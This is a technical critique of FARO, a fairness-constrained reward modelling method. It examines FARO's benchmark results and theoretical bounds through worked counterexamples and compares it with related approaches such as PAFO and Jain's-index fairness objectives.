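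The baseline for BBQ is the original language model, before any reward training. FARO differs from that model in both its training on PRISM and its fairness constraint. The method of choosing an answer may also differ, since Gemma's baseline figures come from an earlier report. The BBQ results don't include an ordinary reward model trained on PRISM with the log loss alone, which would separate these effects.

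Comparing the three constraints gives a partial substitute, because they share the data and the base model. If PRISM training alone explained the improvement, the three columns should be similar. For Gemma they range from 6.81 to 12.96, so the choice of constraint probably matters, although the results are reported without spreads. The equalized-odds version improved BBQ least for all three models. A model can also satisfy this constraint most easily without changing its ranking, so its column may be the closest available match to plain PRISM training. If so, most of the improvement in the other two columns would come from the constraint.

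The HolisticBias results may include the missing baseline, an unconstrained reward model trained on PRISM. The original models also have ratios, and Gemma's 0.712 means that a scorer other than FARO picked less toxic responses than direct sampling would give. The paper doesn't identify that scorer. If it was the unconstrained reward model, Gemma's drop from 0.712 to 0.193 is strong evidence that the constraint works, though the drops for Phi and Qwen are at most 0.08. Toxicity is also an indirect measure of fairness, since the test averages over all prompts and doesn't compare groups.

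Neither test measures preference strength, because picking the top option or the top response uses only the order of the scores. The paper also reports no ECE for any of its language reward models. It lists how much each fairness gap shrank (0.05 to 0.55) but not the starting values, so the remaining gaps are unknown. A straightforward next experiment, which nobody appears to have published, would be to train reward models on PRISM with and without the constraint, fit a temperature to both, and compare ranking accuracy and ECE within each group.

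### What the theorems establish

FARO comes with a certificate that the finished reward model is nearly as fair as the developer asked. With probability 1 − δ, every gap exceeds its tolerance by at most about

ρ + R/√T + √(log(1/δ)/n)

up to constants and logarithms. Here ρ is the error left by stopping each training run early, R is the cap on the penalties, T is the number of rounds, and n is the size of the smallest group. The last term is a sensible warning about small groups. At δ = 0.05 it is about 0.17 for a group of 100 pairs and 0.017 for a group of 10,000.

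The middle term can't be right, because it improves as R shrinks. With R = 0 there are no penalties, so training is ordinary reward training, yet the bound would imply that any accurately trained reward model is fair. In the two-group example, closing the gap takes a λ of about 0.9. If the cap is 0.5, the gap stays at 0.17 however many rounds the algorithm runs. A valid bound would have to require a cap large enough for the penalty to outweigh the log loss.

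The proof also assumes that the averaged model's gap is no larger than the average gap of the T models. This holds if the gap is a convex function of the parameters, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. But FARO limits each gap in both directions, so the gap and its negative would both have to be convex, which is possible only if the gap's graph is straight. The logistic function is curved, so the assumption fails even for a very simple reward model. Developers could avoid the averaging by keeping all T reward models and choosing one at random for each prompt, because the average gap would then be the relevant one. They would still need each training run to come close to the best possible solution, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

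### Smooth gaps and gaps in decisions

The certificate covers the smooth gap, which can be smaller or larger than the gap in actual decisions. Choi and colleagues extend the certificate to decisions by stating, incorrectly, that the smooth gap is always at least as large. If the model gives the chosen response 0.51 on every pair in A and 0.49 on every pair in B, the smooth gap is only 0.02, but the gap in decisions is 1 because the model ranks every pair in A correctly and every pair in B wrongly. With 0.99 in A and 0.51 in B, the smooth gap is 0.48 and the gap in decisions is zero.

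Real reward models spread their probabilities widely, so such extreme cases are unlikely. But a developer who cares about ranking accuracy still has to measure it directly in each group. The algorithm could also use the accuracy gap between groups to adjust λ, because only the training step needs a gradient.

### Whether fairness carries over to the language model

Two further results concern the language model that developers train with the rewards. The first limits how much its group gap can grow under a drift penalty:

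gap after training ≤ gap before training + √(2 × divergence)

The bound holds for any reward, fair or unfair, so it supports the drift penalty and not FARO. It also loosens as β falls, because a weaker penalty allows more divergence. Once the divergence reaches 0.5, the added term is 1, the largest gap possible, so the bound no longer excludes anything. Keeping the best of four responses already gives a divergence of 0.64, by the formula for best-of-n sampling.

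The bound can fail for small groups if the gap is the difference between rates computed within each group, as in the paper's definitions for reward models. Suppose group B supplies 10% of the prompts, and the language model gives detailed answers half the time in both groups. Training raises this rate to 60% in B and doesn't change it in group A. The divergence is 0.020 within B but 0.002 over all prompts, so the bound allows a gap of at most 0.06, while the actual gap is 0.10.

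The paper relies most on its second result, that a language model trained with a FARO reward is at least as fair as one trained with an ordinary reward at the same β, apart from the small error in the certificate. The draft makes this conditional on "standard monotonicity assumptions". The February version drops those words from the theorem, but the proof still depends on the assumptions. Its reasoning is that because larger reward margins lead to larger differences in what the language model writes, a smaller fairness gap in the reward must produce a smaller gap in the language model. That doesn't follow, because the reward gap compares how probable the chosen responses are, while the language model gap compares what the model writes for each group.

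The theorem fails in a small example where two equally large groups choose between a detailed answer and a short one. In group A, 60% of people prefer the detailed answer to every prompt. In group B, 90% prefer it for half of the prompts and 30% prefer it for the rest. The language model initially writes both kinds equally often, and β = 1, so after training it writes the detailed answer as often as the reward model predicts people prefer it. The last column comes from minimizing FARO's objective with a parity tolerance of zero.

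| | Ordinary reward | FARO reward |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer preferred, A | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Detailed answer preferred, first half of B | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Detailed answer preferred, second half of B | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Average probability of the chosen response, A and B | 0.52 and 0.70 | 0.53 and 0.53 |
| Detailed answers after training, A and B | 60% and 60% | 67% and 52% |

The ordinary reward has a parity gap of 0.18, but the language model trained with it treats the groups alike. FARO removes the gap in the reward by making the model overstate group A's preferences and understate group B's, which creates a gap of 15 percentage points in the language model.

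Fairness in the reward can also carry over to the responses. In the earlier example, where both groups favour the same response, the ordinary reward would produce that response 90% of the time in group A and 60% in group B. The constrared reward would produce it 54% and 68% of the time, so the difference shrinks from 30 points to 14. The main experiments can't show which example real data resemble more, because they only use the reward model to choose among existing answers.

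The closest test varied β for Gemma with the demographic-parity reward and plotted the fairness gap against BBQ accuracy. The February version calls the trade-off particularly robust for β between 0.03 and 0.1. The draft calls the same kind of experiment surprisingly sensitive to β and gives 0.05, which is within that range, as an example. The February version also says that fairness transfers more efficiently than with post-hoc methods, but the experiment it describes uses only FARO rewards.

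The final proposition is that varying the tolerances and β traces a non-empty Pareto frontier, a set of models for which developers can't improve accuracy without reducing fairness, or improve fairness without reducing accuracy. Almost any bounded family of models has such a frontier, including thresholded models, so the proposition doesn't show that FARO's frontier is better than another method's.

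### Other ways to train fairer rewards

Before FARO, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to correct group differences in reward models in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*. They audited reward models across nine attributes, including age, gender and ethnicity, examining how well the models agree with each group of users and which groups' responses the models prefer. They present their correction as the first method for reducing such disparities. FARO's claim to be first is narrower and concerns theory.

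Another approach is to improve the worst-served group without harming the others, rather than forcing groups to be equal. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models that adapt to individual users. It groups users by how common their preferences are, not by demographics. Ordinary training favours common preferences because they supply more of the training pairs.

PAFO trains a reward model on all users' pairs, then fine-tunes a separate copy as a specialist on each minority group's pairs. For each pair, a single final model tries to match both the human label and the preference probability from the specialist for that user's group. Developers need the group labels only during training, although the final model still uses a user's identity and past choices. The table gives ranking accuracy in percent on two datasets.

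| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry training | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| P-RLHF, an existing personalized method | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| Fairness regularization | 71.33 | 90.06 | 69.13 | 78.98 |
| Extra weight on minority pairs | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |

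On DSP, ordinary training does worse than guessing for minority users, presumably because it learns the majority's preferences and minority users often prefer the opposite. P-RLHF recovers most of that loss without any fairness mechanism, so it is the better baseline for PAFO. PAFO adds nearly 5 percentage points for minority users on both datasets without reducing accuracy for the majority. Giving minority pairs extra weight also helps minority users, but on DSP it lowers the majority's accuracy by 2 points. Fairness regularization, the method in the table most similar to FARO, improves accuracy slightly for both groups on Personal-LLM and almost not at all on DSP.

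PAFO's use of probabilities as targets could also help with preference strength. If the specialist gives a response a 0.7 probability of being preferred and the final model gives it 0.9, training towards the target lowers the margin, which training on a single yes-or-no label in favour of that response never does. This helps only if the specialists are calibrated, and specialists trained on few pairs may well be overconfident. The comparison measures ranking accuracy and how evenly it is spread over users, so it doesn't show whether the targets improve preference strength.

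Some fairness objectives work directly against preference strength. Ouyang and colleagues, who define fairness as an even spread of rewards over the data, add a term to the log loss that is largest when every pair has the same margin. One version is Jain's index, a measure from the study of shared resources:

index = (sum of margins)² / (number of pairs × sum of squared margins)

Equal positive margins give an index of 1. The calibrated margins of 2.2 and 0.4 from the two-group example give 0.68, so the term would push the model to assign the same strength to a near-unanimous preference and a slight one. Ranking accuracy on RewardBench and on Anthropic's comparisons stayed about the same, as one would expect if the damage is to the margins. A second version multiplies the average log-probability of the chosen responses by a power of the index. Since that average is negative, this version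 favours even margins only if the exponent is also negative.

A reward model can also judge fairness. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall et al., 2025) trains one to score the reasoning that a language model writes before a decision, such as whether to grant bail or a loan. The system samples several lines of reasoning and gives less weight in the decision to those that look biased. The evaluation measures accuracy and the gaps in equalized odds and equal opportunity between groups of people affected by the decisions. These measures resemble FARO's census results more than its language results, but they describe the system's decisions, not the accuracy of the reward model's probabilities. Although high-stakes decisions are the paper's motivation, the model card lists them as outside the intended use.
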